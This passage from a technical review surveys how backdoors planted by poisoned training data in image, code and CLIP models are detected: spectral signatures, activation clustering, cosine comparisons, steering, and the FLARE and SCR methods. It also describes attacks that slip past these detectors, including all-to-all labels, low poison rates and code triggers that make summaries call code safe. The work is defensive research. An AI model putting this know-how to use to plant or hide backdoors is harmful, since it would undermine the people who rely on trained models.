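*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports the failure at low e in practice. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the spectral method removed the backdoor when at least 512 poisoned images were added to the 5,000 clean ones. It failed with 64 to 256, although 125 were enough for an attack success rate of 63 per cent. In those cases it removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one trained without a defence.

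Hayase and colleagues explain the failure the same way as the worked example does. The gap often lies in a direction where clean samples vary little, so stronger natural variation in other directions hides it. They fix this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening lowers the natural variance from 3 to 1 and leaves the variance along the gap at 1.25, so the test succeeds even at e = 0.01. Because the clean variance has to be estimated from data that include poisoned samples, Hayase and colleagues use statistical methods that tolerate a small share of outliers.

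Whitening also gives some evidence that poisoned images differ from clean ones along more than one direction, even with a very simple trigger. In one test with 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, scoring by the top whitened direction missed 118 of them, while scoring by the length of the whole whitened vector missed only three. Errors in estimating the clean variance could also contribute to this difference.

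The opposite failure appears when half of a class is poisoned. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1, 5 and 10 per cent of all CIFAR-10 training images. Because the target class has only 5,000 clean images, the poisoned fraction of that class, e, was about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5. The chance that a random poisoned image outranked a random clean one was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55, where 0.5 means guessing.

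The first drop comes mostly from Tamang's scoring method, which ranks images within each class and then pools the classes. Even perfect separation inside the target class would give only 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The collapse at 10 per cent is a real effect, which Tamang calls unexplained. But it is expected from the last row of the table, because the two populations get the same scores at e = 0.5.

### Activation clustering

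Chen and colleagues take each training sample's feature vector from the last hidden layer and group the vectors by label. They reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. They then split each group in two with k-means, which starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

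K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for judging them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- Train a new network without one cluster and let it classify the missing samples. The cluster is poisoned if fewer of them receive their given label than receive the most common other class.
- Compare the sizes. A cluster is suspicious if its share of the class is below the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.
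- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the other. If two clusters fit well, the smaller one is probably poisoned.

They tested the method on MNIST digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the main digit experiment, they poisoned 10 per cent of every class, using a trigger meant to make the model read each digit as the next one. The method put 99.97 per cent of the samples in the right group, compared with 59 per cent when they clustered raw pixels. They also labelled stop signs bearing a sticker as speed limits, and added a signature to positive reviews that they labelled negative. Clustering was perfect in both cases. Accuracy stayed above 99.8 per cent when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images from three other classes.

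The retraining rule was the most reliable. It divides the number of samples in a cluster that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. Over ten classes, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and two of the ten poisoned classes scoring only 0.09 and 0.10. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30.

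The size rule can fail even when the clustering is correct. Tamang's version ignores any cluster with more than 35 per cent of its class. It found 96 per cent of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images when they made up a third of the target class, and none when they made up half. In two of five runs on clean data, it also flagged about 3 per cent of the images. Tamang does not know why, but suggests that natural subgroups within a class may be responsible.

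Both 2018 methods need the suspect training set, the network's internal activations and the means to retrain, so a company that downloads only a finished network cannot use them. They do not need a trusted clean dataset. Tran and colleagues also assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. *GradSentry* (2026), which presents a method for filtering fine-tuning data for language models, argues that defences that compare many samples with one another need enough data, especially when poisoned samples are rare.

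### Where the gap comes from

The gap is the difference between a horse with the trigger and a real dog, whereas the shift is the difference between the same horse with and without the trigger. In the first section's network with three features, the triggered horse is at (4, 2, 3) and the clean dog is at (1, 1, 3), so the gap is (3, 1, 0), which is at a right angle to the backdoor direction (0, 0, 1). Both methods could therefore separate these samples perfectly by their horse features, without using the backdoor direction.

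Chen and colleagues' data suggest that something like this happens in real networks. When they plotted poisoned and clean digits together, the poisoned samples lay close to clean samples of their original classes. They argue that clustering works because a backdoored network still has to distinguish horses from dogs, so a horse labelled "dog" keeps much of its horse representation. This fits the case in which the trigger overrides natural features but leaves them in place.

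These results support the first of the four claims behind a backdoor subspace, that triggered inputs shift consistently, more than the other three. The model classified the poisoned samples in these experiments as the target class, so the trigger must have changed their features, and as a group their features differ from those of clean samples with the same label. But part of that difference comes from the samples' original class. Measuring the trigger's own effect requires comparing triggered images with clean images of both classes, for example by cosine similarity.

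The evidence that backdoors use few directions is mixed. One direction was often enough for Tran and colleagues, but after whitening, a single direction missed many poisoned images. Neither method tests whether natural features use those directions too. Hayase and colleagues found that clean target-class samples vary little along the gap, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues' theory that backdoors form most easily where clean data vary least. This doesn't rule out natural features using that direction, since a direction in which dogs hardly vary may still distinguish horses from ships.

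These experiments also do not show that the gap causes the network's behaviour. Both groups removed or relabelled training samples and then retrained. Attack success fell, which shows that those samples caused the backdoor, but neither group deleted a direction from the original network to see whether the backdoor stopped working. The methods depend on the two populations separating, which does not happen for every attack.

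### Models of program code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, applied spectral signatures to networks that read a function and predict its name. Their triggers were dead code, which never runs. Because the outputs are sequences of words, they searched the whole training set together instead of label by label. The poisoned samples were modified copies of randomly chosen training functions. On average, they differed from the other samples only by the trigger, so the gap between the two groups' average features is essentially the average shift the trigger causes.

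This makes their results better evidence of a consistent shift than the image experiments. In a network that processes code as a sequence of tokens, the method found at least 99.6 per cent of poisoned samples when the trigger and the target output were both fixed. However, detection depended heavily on the layer used. In a second network, which processes code as a syntax tree, the method's detection rate for the same attack at a 5 per cent poison rate was 18 per cent using the encoder's output and 97 per cent using the vectors that the attention mechanism passes to the decoder.

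Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also found that one direction was often not enough. They scored each sample by the length of its projection onto the top k directions and settled on k = 10, which became a standard setting for code models. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether this setting worked well in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They trained networks to summarise Python functions and planted backdoors that made the summary say the function was safe. The triggers were either fixed, generated at random from a grammar, or adapted to the surrounding code.

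For each trigger type and poison rate they tried 28 settings. They varied k from 1 to 50, removed 10 or 15 per cent of the data, and took feature vectors from one of two code models, CodeBERT or CodeT5. They then retrained and measured the attack success rate, which had been 100 per cent without a defence. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, both the usual and the best settings reduced it to zero for all three triggers. At higher rates the choice often mattered:

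| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Random from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Random from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the code | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the code | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points across six attacks, including one with a success rate of zero either way. The average over the other five is 50 points. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Le and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the attack success rates, which a real defender couldn't measure without knowing the trigger.

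At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the number of directions had the clearest effect. The average attack success rate was 98 per cent with one to three directions and 11 per cent with ten or more. The worked example suggests a reason. At e = 0.01 the gap is too weak to be the strongest direction, but it may still rank among the top ten or twenty. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi offer another explanation, that varied code triggers affect many directions at once. But using only a few directions failed even against the fixed trigger, which is identical in every sample, so competition from natural variation probably accounts for much of the effect.

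At 5 and 10 per cent, using fewer directions worked better by 6 and 2 points respectively, but both differences are within the margin of error. Removing 15 per cent of the data instead of 10 lowered the average attack success rate from 78 to 67 per cent. CodeBERT's feature vectors worked better against grammar-based triggers and CodeT5's against adaptive ones, though the averages for the adaptive triggers were very uncertain.

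Finding most of the poisoned samples is often not enough. In these experiments, the attack succeeded every time with a poison rate of only 1 per cent. If a defender starts at 10 per cent and removes nine out of ten poisoned samples, about 1 per cent of the remaining data is still poisoned, which may be enough to plant the backdoor again. The share of poisoned samples removed was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome (rank correlation 0.31). The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor (0.76). *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for spoken commands, where the spectral method removed 70 per cent of the poisoned samples but the attack still succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time.

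Le and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer 1.5-billion-parameter language model for code, at a 1 per cent poison rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the attack success rate for the adaptive trigger, from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and for the grammar-based one, from 100 to 50 per cent, but left it at 100 per cent for the fixed trigger.

Both 2018 methods do much worse when the poisoned samples share no trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in a training set with insecure code for the same task and left the task descriptions unchanged. The F1 score, which combines missed samples and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, never exceeded 0.34 for spectral signatures or 0.40 for clustering, even with a fifth of the data poisoned. This result is consistent with the methods depending on a common shift,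 but the training set had only about 1,200 examples and the networks differed from those in the other code studies.

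## Cosine similarity between triggered images and the classes

The searches for poisoned training samples mixed the trigger's effect with that of the image's original class. A researcher who knows the trigger can separate the two by passing the same image through the network with and without it, and then comparing both feature vectors with those of the classes. Three comparisons answer three questions:

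- An input with and without the trigger: how far did the trigger move it?
- A triggered input and clean images of its own class: what did it lose?
- A triggered input and clean images of the target class: does it imitate that class, or does it only receive the label?

### Making the comparisons

1. Take clean images from every class except the target, keep those that the network labels correctly, and add the trigger to a copy of each. Discard any pair whose copy doesn't get the target label.
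2. Record the feature vectors of both versions at several layers. Also record those of a separate set of clean images from every class.
3. At each layer, average the clean vectors over all classes and subtract this average from every vector. This is centring.
4. Compute the cosine between the two versions of each image.
5. Compute the cosine of each version with the mean of its own class.
6. Compute the cosine of each version with the mean of the target class. Do the same for clean target-class images that did not contribute to the mean, which gives the level that a perfect imitation would reach.

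The last two steps require the version without the trigger because classes already resemble one another. In the three-feature network from the first section, the clean horse (4, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.37 with the clean dog (1, 1, 3). The trigger moves the horse to (4, 2, 3) and raises the cosine to 0.84, so the horse now resembles a dog. In the four-feature version, where dogs raise the third feature and the trigger raises the fourth, the triggered horse is at (4, 2, 0, 3) and the dog at (1, 1, 3, 0). The cosine then falls from 0.37 to 0.34, although the network still classifies the horse as a dog. It falls because the trigger lengthens the horse's vector mostly along the fourth feature, which is zero for the dog.

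A trigger can lower a horse image's cosine with its own class without removing any horse features. If a trigger moves the image from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 30), its cosine with the original drops to 0.14 while the horse feature stays at 4. The projection onto the class's direction shrinks only if the trigger removes something, so checking it as well as the cosine can show whether the trigger overrules natural features or replaces them.

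Centring matters because feature vectors often share a large common part. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but after subtracting the common part (10, 0, 0) they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Activations that have passed through ReLU always have a common part, since none of them is negative. Two long, unrelated lists of random numbers from a bell curve around zero have a cosine of about 0.32 once their negative numbers are set to zero, so two images with a raw cosine of 0.3 may be unrelated.

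The choice of average matters too. Subtracting the target class's own mean would leave the vectors of clean dog images scattered around zero, where their directions mean little. Subtracting the average over all classes gives ten equally distinct classes a cosine of −0.11 with one another, so an unrelated class should have a cosine of about −0.11. Differences between vectors, such as a backdoor direction and a chat model's refusal direction, need no centring because the common part cancels.

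### Overlap with the target class's own features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports the third comparison for eight triggers, but only for the features that the target class relies on. The researchers pick out those features with the weights described in the first section. For a class k, these weights form a mask v that minimises

Σ [ L(g(v ⊙ φ(x)), k) − L(g((1 − v) ⊙ φ(x)), k) ].

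The sum runs over ten clean images x of the class. Here φ(x) is the feature vector, g is the rest of the network, and L is the loss for the label k. For the clean dog image with features (1, 1, 3), the mask (0, 0, 1) keeps (0, 0, 3), which scores 6 for dog and 0 for the other classes. The mask discards (1, 1, 0), which scores 0 for dog.

The overlap between an image z and the target class t is then the average, over clean target-class images x, of

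max(0, cos(φ(z), v_t ⊙ φ(x))).

The table gives this overlap on CIFAR-10 at four depths. In each pair, the first number is for triggered images from other classes and the second is for clean images of the target class. The last column gives the overlap for images from other classes without the trigger. The researchers don't say which layer this column comes from, but the target-class values they list beside it match those of the 17th layer.

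| Trigger | 5th layer | 9th layer | 13th layer | 17th layer | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.31 |
| One pixel | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Blended patch | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.28 |
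| Image warp (WaNet) | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Input-aware | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.24 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.26 |

For six triggers, the overlap is lower at the 17th layer than at the 5th. The fall is uneven, since the patch's overlap goes back up from 0.21 to 0.32 and the warp's rises to 0.53 before it drops. For the input-aware trigger, which takes a different form on each image, and the BPP trigger, the overlap rises to 0.58 and 0.63 respectively.

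Part of this difference comes from the networks. The researchers trained the warp, input-aware and BPP backdoors on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, and the other five on ResNet-18. The three backdoors on the variant are the only ones whose overlap rises between the 5th and 9th layers, and it rises for clean target-class images as well as triggered ones. But the network can't explain why the warp's overlap falls to 0.33 at the 17th layer, because the overlaps of the other two backdoors on the same variant don't fall that far.

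The first six triggers lower the overlap slightly, by 0.01 to 0.07, from its value in the column without the trigger. The same thing happened in the four-feature network, where the trigger had its own feature. The input-aware trigger raises the overlap from 0.24 to 0.58, about two thirds of the way to the value for a real target-class image, and BPP raises it nearly four fifths of the way. So the first six triggers give an image the target class's label without its features, while the input-aware and BPP triggers largely imitate the class.

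In the label-consistent attack, the triggered images have an overlap of only 0.22, even though the poisoned samples are genuine images of the target class and a network could easily have tied the trigger to the features of that class.

These are averages of raw cosines, so they don't show how much individual images vary. The researchers attribute the overlap between classes without a trigger to shared attributes such as eyes and legs, but a component common to all the activations could produce similar numbers. They also measured overlap only with the target class. A trigger could share no features with dogs but still share some with ships, so the results only partly support the claim that natural features don't use the backdoor's directions.

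### A detector that searches at right angles

The researchers use the low overlap to improve existing backdoor detectors. They motivate the method with a linear classifier, in which the score of class k for a feature vector y is w_k · y. They assume that the weights w_k of an ordinary class are a sum of its own training vectors with nonnegative coefficients. The target class's weights contain one more term, αb, where b is a poisoned sample and α is positive.

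A simple detector finds the highest score that a unit vector can reach for each class, and flags any class whose maximum is unusually high. This maximum is the length of w_k, so a clean class with strong natural features can score as high as the target class, which then doesn't stand out. If the detector searches only unit vectors orthogonal to the clean training vectors of class k, the maximum for an ordinary class is zero, because its weights are a linear combination of those training vectors. For the target class, the maximum is the length of the part of αb orthogonal to the clean target images, which is positive.

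This argument holds even if the trigger has no separate direction. The vector b represents a whole poisoned sample, such as a horse with a patch, so the remaining part includes horse features and would be positive even if the trigger pointed exactly along a dog feature. Training also tends to push a class's weights away from images of other classes, so the maximum for an ordinary class would rarely be exactly zero.

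A strict right angle is impractical in a real network, because 5,000 clean images could span all 512 dimensions and leave nothing to search. The researchers use a penalty instead. The detector that benefits most looks for an input z that maximises the margin between the score of class t and the next-highest score. With the penalty it maximises

margin_t(z) − λ C_t(z),

where C_t(z) is the overlap defined above and λ is 400. If one class still reaches an unusually large margin, the detector reports it as the target.

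The table gives the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10, from five runs on each of ten networks. A verdict on a backdoored network is correct only if the detector names the right target class. The researchers chose the lowest poison rates at which the attacks still worked well, between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and repeated four of the attacks at 10 per cent.

| Network | Low poison rate, original | Low poison rate, with penalty | 10% poison rate, original | 10% poison rate, with penalty |
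|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% | – | – |
| Patch | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Image warp | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| BPP | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

For the chessboard, one-pixel and blended triggers, the original detector was already at 98 per cent or above. The penalty helped most with the label-consistent trigger, which has almost the lowest overlap with the target class, and the BPP trigger, which has the highest. The gain therefore doesn't depend on how separate the trigger is from the target class.

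A test with a dog's face supports the same conclusion. The researchers used parts of the face as a trigger for the class "dog", and as they made these parts more visible, the cosine similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 of real dogs. The detector still named the target class in 90 per cent of runs. It seems to work as long as some part of the backdoor remains after the penalty suppresses the natural features, so its success is weak evidence for a separate backdoor subspace, and the cosine similarities are better evidence of whether one exists.

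### Where in the network to measure

The penalty worked best with features from the last convolutional layer. For a patch that changes only one class into another, detection rose from 74 per cent with the 9th layer to 96 per cent with the last. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) found that the last feature layer can be a poor choice for recognising individual triggered inputs.

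Jebreel and colleagues averaged the features of clean target-class images at every layer and computed the cosine similarity between each test image's features and that average. They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset. In the second half of the network, clean target-class images move towards their class average before triggered images do. The difference peaks at what they call the critical layer. After that layer, the trigger takes effect and the triggered images also approach the target class.

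In one network for traffic signs, images with a patch had become similar to the target class by the last feature layer. A detector using that layer caught 1 per cent of them, compared with nearly 100 per cent around the critical layer. Switching layers in the same way raised the share caught by activation clustering from 0.3 to 96 per cent. For the warp trigger on CIFAR-10, detection using the last block of layers caught 60 per cent of triggered images, compared with 98 per cent using the block before it.

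A defender can find the right layers without any triggered images. For each layer in the second half of the network, the method measures how much the cosine similarity between clean target-class images and their average rises from the previous layer. The critical layer is usually the one with the largest rise or one of the two before it. The detector adds up an image's cosine similarities at these three layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average.

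Jebreel and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity works better than ordinary distance. Cosine ignores length, so it treats (4, 2, 3) and (8, 4, 6) in the three-feature network as identical, even though every score in the second is doubled. This is useful when images differ in how strongly they activate the same features. With a threshold of two standard deviations, cosine detected 99.8 per cent of images with an input-aware trigger, with a false alarm rate of 3.9 per cent. Distance detected 71 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent. However, cosine would miss a trigger that only made the existing features stronger.

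One result from the last convolutional layer seems to contradict the low overlaps. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues compared two vectors that start at a class's clean mean, one ending at that class's triggered mean and the other at the target class's mean. The vectors aligned well, which suggests that triggers move images towards the target class.

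But both vectors start at the same point, and this alone can raise the cosine. Suppose horses are at (1, 0, 0), dogs at (0, 1, 0) and triggered horses at (0, 0, 1). The vectors from horse to triggered horse and from horse to dog are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0.5. Triggered horses and dogs are orthogonal in this example, and the cosine is positive only because both vectors point away from horses. Comparing the triggered images directly with the target class avoids this problem.

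### Matching a caption without its meaning

CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space. It classifies an image by finding the text, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the image's. Since many texts have the same meaning, researchers can check whether a triggered image matches the target class or only one particular text.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, found that a clean image lies close both to its predicted caption and to other texts with the same meaning. A poisoned image lies close to the target caption but far from the equivalent texts. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate stand for the meaning "dog" and the others for details of wording:

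| | Cosine with target caption (3, 2, 0) | Cosine with paraphrase (3, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean dog (1, 0, 0) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Triggered image (1, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The triggered image matches the caption better than a photo of a real dog does, but the match depends mostly on the caption's wording. Song and colleagues use this finding to detect poisoned images. They build a low-dimensional subspace from texts equivalent to the predicted caption, find the region of that subspace that best separates clean from poisoned images, and flag images that lie far from that region. Their detector clearly outperformed earlier ones.

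In *BDetCLIP*, Niu, He and colleagues (2024) similarly found that the match between a triggered image and a class description hardly changes when the description's meaning does. In both studies, the match depends on something other than meaning, much as the six triggers on CIFAR-10 produce the target label without the target's features. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) adds that poisoned samples in CLIP have far fewer close neighbours than clean ones. This would be expected if poisoned samples occupied a region without natural images, but they may also have few neighbours because they are rare.

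### Causes and unknown triggers

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors, but it can't show why the network gives a particular answer. For example, a trigger might strongly raise a feature that has zero weight in every class score. The cosine similarity between the triggered and clean images would fall sharply, but deleting that feature wouldn't change the predicted label. Finding the cause requires changing the features and running the rest of the network.

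Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, did this by steering. They computed the average shift from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger, subtracted it from the features of triggered images at one layer, and checked whether the network gave the true label. These are their results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the five positions numbered from the first layer to the last block:

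| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | After steering at the best position | After steering at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% | 5% | 92% (position 2) | 79% |
| Blended pattern | 94% | 0.2% | 93% (position 1) | 51% |
| Image warp | 91% | 4% | 90% (position 3) | 60% |
| Input-aware | 91% | 3% | 88% (position 5) | 88% |

The average shift therefore accounts for most of the backdoor's effect, provided one subtracts it at the right layer. That layer varies with the trigger and is often earlier than Jebreel and colleagues' critical layer. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that steering works best at the earliest layer where the trigger produces a stable shift, before later layers discard the image's content.

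For the input-aware trigger, subtracting one average shift at the last block restores the true label for most images, so the shifts must be fairly consistent there. Yet in the same type of network, this trigger makes images much more similar to the target class at the last convolutional layer. A backdoor can therefore shift images in a common direction that natural features also use. Steering only the triggered images doesn't reveal this overlap, because it leaves the direction in clean images.

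All these measurements also require the trigger, and they apply only to that trigger. The class subspace researchers trained networks with ten different triggers, and their detector identified the right target class in 98 per cent of runs. A defender who knows the target class still doesn't know which way each trigger moves an image, and a cosine measured with one trigger gives no information about the direction of the other nine.

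## Attacks whose poisoned samples do not form a separate cluster

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate groups in feature space. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) confirmed that the assumption holds for many existing attacks and showed that an attacker can make it fail. A cluster may be missing because the trigger causes no consistent shift, because the shift is too small to distinguish from natural differences, or because it appears at a layer nobody examined.

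### Why all-to-all labels rule out a common shift

In an all-to-all attack, a triggered horse should become a ship, a triggered ship a dog, and so on, until the last class becomes the first. Suppose the trigger adds the same shift to every image's feature vector at the last feature layer. Because the output layer is linear, the shift then adds a fixed amount c_k to the score of class k, whatever the image shows. To move a correctly classified image from class i to class i + 1, these amounts must satisfy

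c_{i+1} − c_i > score_i − score_{i+1} > 0.

So each amount has to be larger than the one before it. But the last class must turn into the first, which requires the first amount to be larger than the last. These requirements contradict each other, so no single shift can carry out the whole attack at this layer.

The shifts can still have a part in common. In this invented network with three classes, the fourth feature records that the trigger is present:

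| Image | Without trigger | With trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, becomes ship | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 3) | (−4, 4, 0, 3) |
| Ship, becomes dog | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 3) | (0, −4, 4, 3) |
| Dog, becomes horse | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 3) | (4, 0, −4, 3) |

The average shift is (0, 0, 0, 3), so the backdoor direction is (0, 0, 0, 1). Each shift has a cosine of only 0.47 with that direction. Deleting it leaves the triggered horse at (0, 4, 0, 0), which is still classified as a ship. If the network dropped the fourth feature before this layer, the average shift would be zero and triggered horses would coincide with real ships.

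Earlier layers are different because the network after them isn't linear. The trigger could shift every image's representation in the same way at those layers, and later layers could combine that shift with the image's class to choose the label.

### Looking at every layer

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared layers directly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a patch or an image warp as the trigger and three kinds of labels: one target class, all-to-all, and untargeted, where each poisoned sample gets a random label.

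The first check was whether the network learned the trigger early. With one target class, the attack success rate approached 100 per cent within ten epochs for both triggers. With all-to-all labels it stayed below clean accuracy, and with random labels it was close to zero. The trigger is a less convenient shortcut in the all-to-all and random-label attacks because it doesn't determine the label by itself.

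They then plotted the features of 2,000 training samples at several depths. With all-to-all labels, patched samples separated from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, such as the 6th and 10th, and less so in deep ones. We would expect this if the network detects the patch first and combines it with the image's class later. Warped samples with all-to-all labels hardly separated at most layers. The plots used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep near neighbours together, so two groups can overlap in the plot even if some direction in the full feature space separates them.

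Their defence, also called FLARE, therefore pools all the layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces, keep the single activation that is least likely given the map's usual mean and variance.
2. Join these numbers from all layers into one list per sample, and compress the lists to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the whole training set by density, ignoring the labels. If the clean samples don't hold together as one group, drop the last layer and repeat.
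4. Split the data into two clusters and flag the more stable one as poisoned.

Stability measures how long a cluster survives as the clustering program reduces the distance allowed between neighbours. If a cluster first appears at a neighbour distance of 0.5 and breaks up at 0.2, its stability is 1/0.2 − 1/0.5 = 3. Poisoned samples tend to form a tight, stable cluster because they share a trigger. Deep layers are removed first because they separate the clean classes. Hou and colleagues call the remaining layers a "stable subspace", but this is a set of layers and is unrelated to a backdoor subspace.

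The table gives the share of poisoned samples detected for nine of the 22 attacks tested at a poison rate of 10 per cent.

| Labels | Trigger | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Patch | 99.5% | 100% |
| One target | Blended | 0% | 100% |
| One target | Warp | 90% | 98% |
| All-to-all | Patch | 0% | 100% |
| All-to-all | Blended | 0% | 99.6% |
| All-to-all | Warp | 0% | 96% |
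| Untargeted | Patch | 1% | 100% |
| Untargeted | Blended | 0% | 99% |
| Untargeted | Warp | 0% | 81% |

FLARE wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of clean samples in any of the 22 attacks. It also found 92 per cent of the poisoned samples in an attack designed to reduce separation, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of clean samples. The signal was therefore present in these networks, but spread over layers that the older methods did not use. A cruder version that kept one number per layer still found 90 per cent of the patched samples with all-to-all labels. Triggered images from every class must share something at some depth, because they end up in one cluster.

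The zeros for activation clustering may understate the separation in the last layer. In the all-to-all runs, the method flagged almost no poisoned samples but about 10 per cent of the clean ones, equivalent to one class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it flagged about 0.5 per cent, again equivalent to one class. When Hou and colleagues removed the flagged samples from CIFAR-10 and retrained, clean accuracy fell by about ten points, roughly the drop expected from losing one class. One explanation is that the method separated poisoned from clean samples in one class but removed the clean cluster instead of the poisoned one.

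### A faint but shared direction

FLARE did much worse when another group tested it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used single-target attacks, mostly at poison rates of 1 to 5 per cent, and included only attacks that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On three image collections, FLARE found on average 41, 53 and 33 per cent of the poisoned samples, respectively. The two papers conflict on a trigger that takes a different, invisible form on each image. Hou and colleagues report nearly perfect detection at poison rates from 2 to 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that, at a rate of 5 per cent, FLARE caught 1 per cent of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged half the clean ones. Differences in how each group set up the attack or the defence could explain the conflict.

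Yang and colleagues' own method removes natural variation before it looks for a trigger. The defender needs about 30 trusted images per class. For each training sample with feature vector h, the method finds the weighted average of trusted vectors h_j from the same class that comes closest to it, and keeps the residual

r = h − Σ a_j h_j, where every a_j ≥ 0 and Σ a_j = 1.

For example, suppose the trusted images are a small dog at (1, 0, 3) and a large dog at (5, 0, 3), and the sample is a large dog with a trigger, at (5, 2, 3). Subtracting the class mean leaves (2, 2, 0), which mixes size with the trigger, whereas subtracting the best weighted average leaves (0, 2, 0), which is only the trigger's contribution.

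The method then estimates a direction that many residuals in a class share, and scores each sample by its projection onto that direction. It detected at least 98 per cent of the poisoned samples in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset, and average false alarm rates stayed below 2 per cent. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by the length of the residual alone, detection fell to 70, 16 and 25 per cent on the three datasets. So the shared direction of the residuals distinguishes poisoned samples from clean ones much better than their length does.

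This is good evidence of a consistent shift, but the residual of a horse labelled "dog" also contains horse features, as does the gap that spectral signatures detect. Clean-label attacks largely avoid this problem because their poisoned samples show the target class. The method found at least 99.9 per cent of the poisoned samples in each of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. FLARE had found none in one of these attacks, where the trigger is a meaningful attribute of the picture that varies from image to image.

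Clean classes also had shared directions. The method normally examines only classes whose shared shift is unusually strong compared with the others. Without that check, it flagged 47 to 63 per cent of clean samples. The check suits attacks with a single target class, so these results don't apply to all-to-all attacks, where every class receives poisoned samples.

### Triggers that are natural features

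The false alarms in clean classes are an example of the problem Khaddaj and colleagues raise, that one cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large photo collection. First, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. The altered training pictures are plausible and correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag them but not, for example, pictures of cats on sofas. The second example, like the deer antlers, needs no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis ball", which by most definitions would count as a backdoor.

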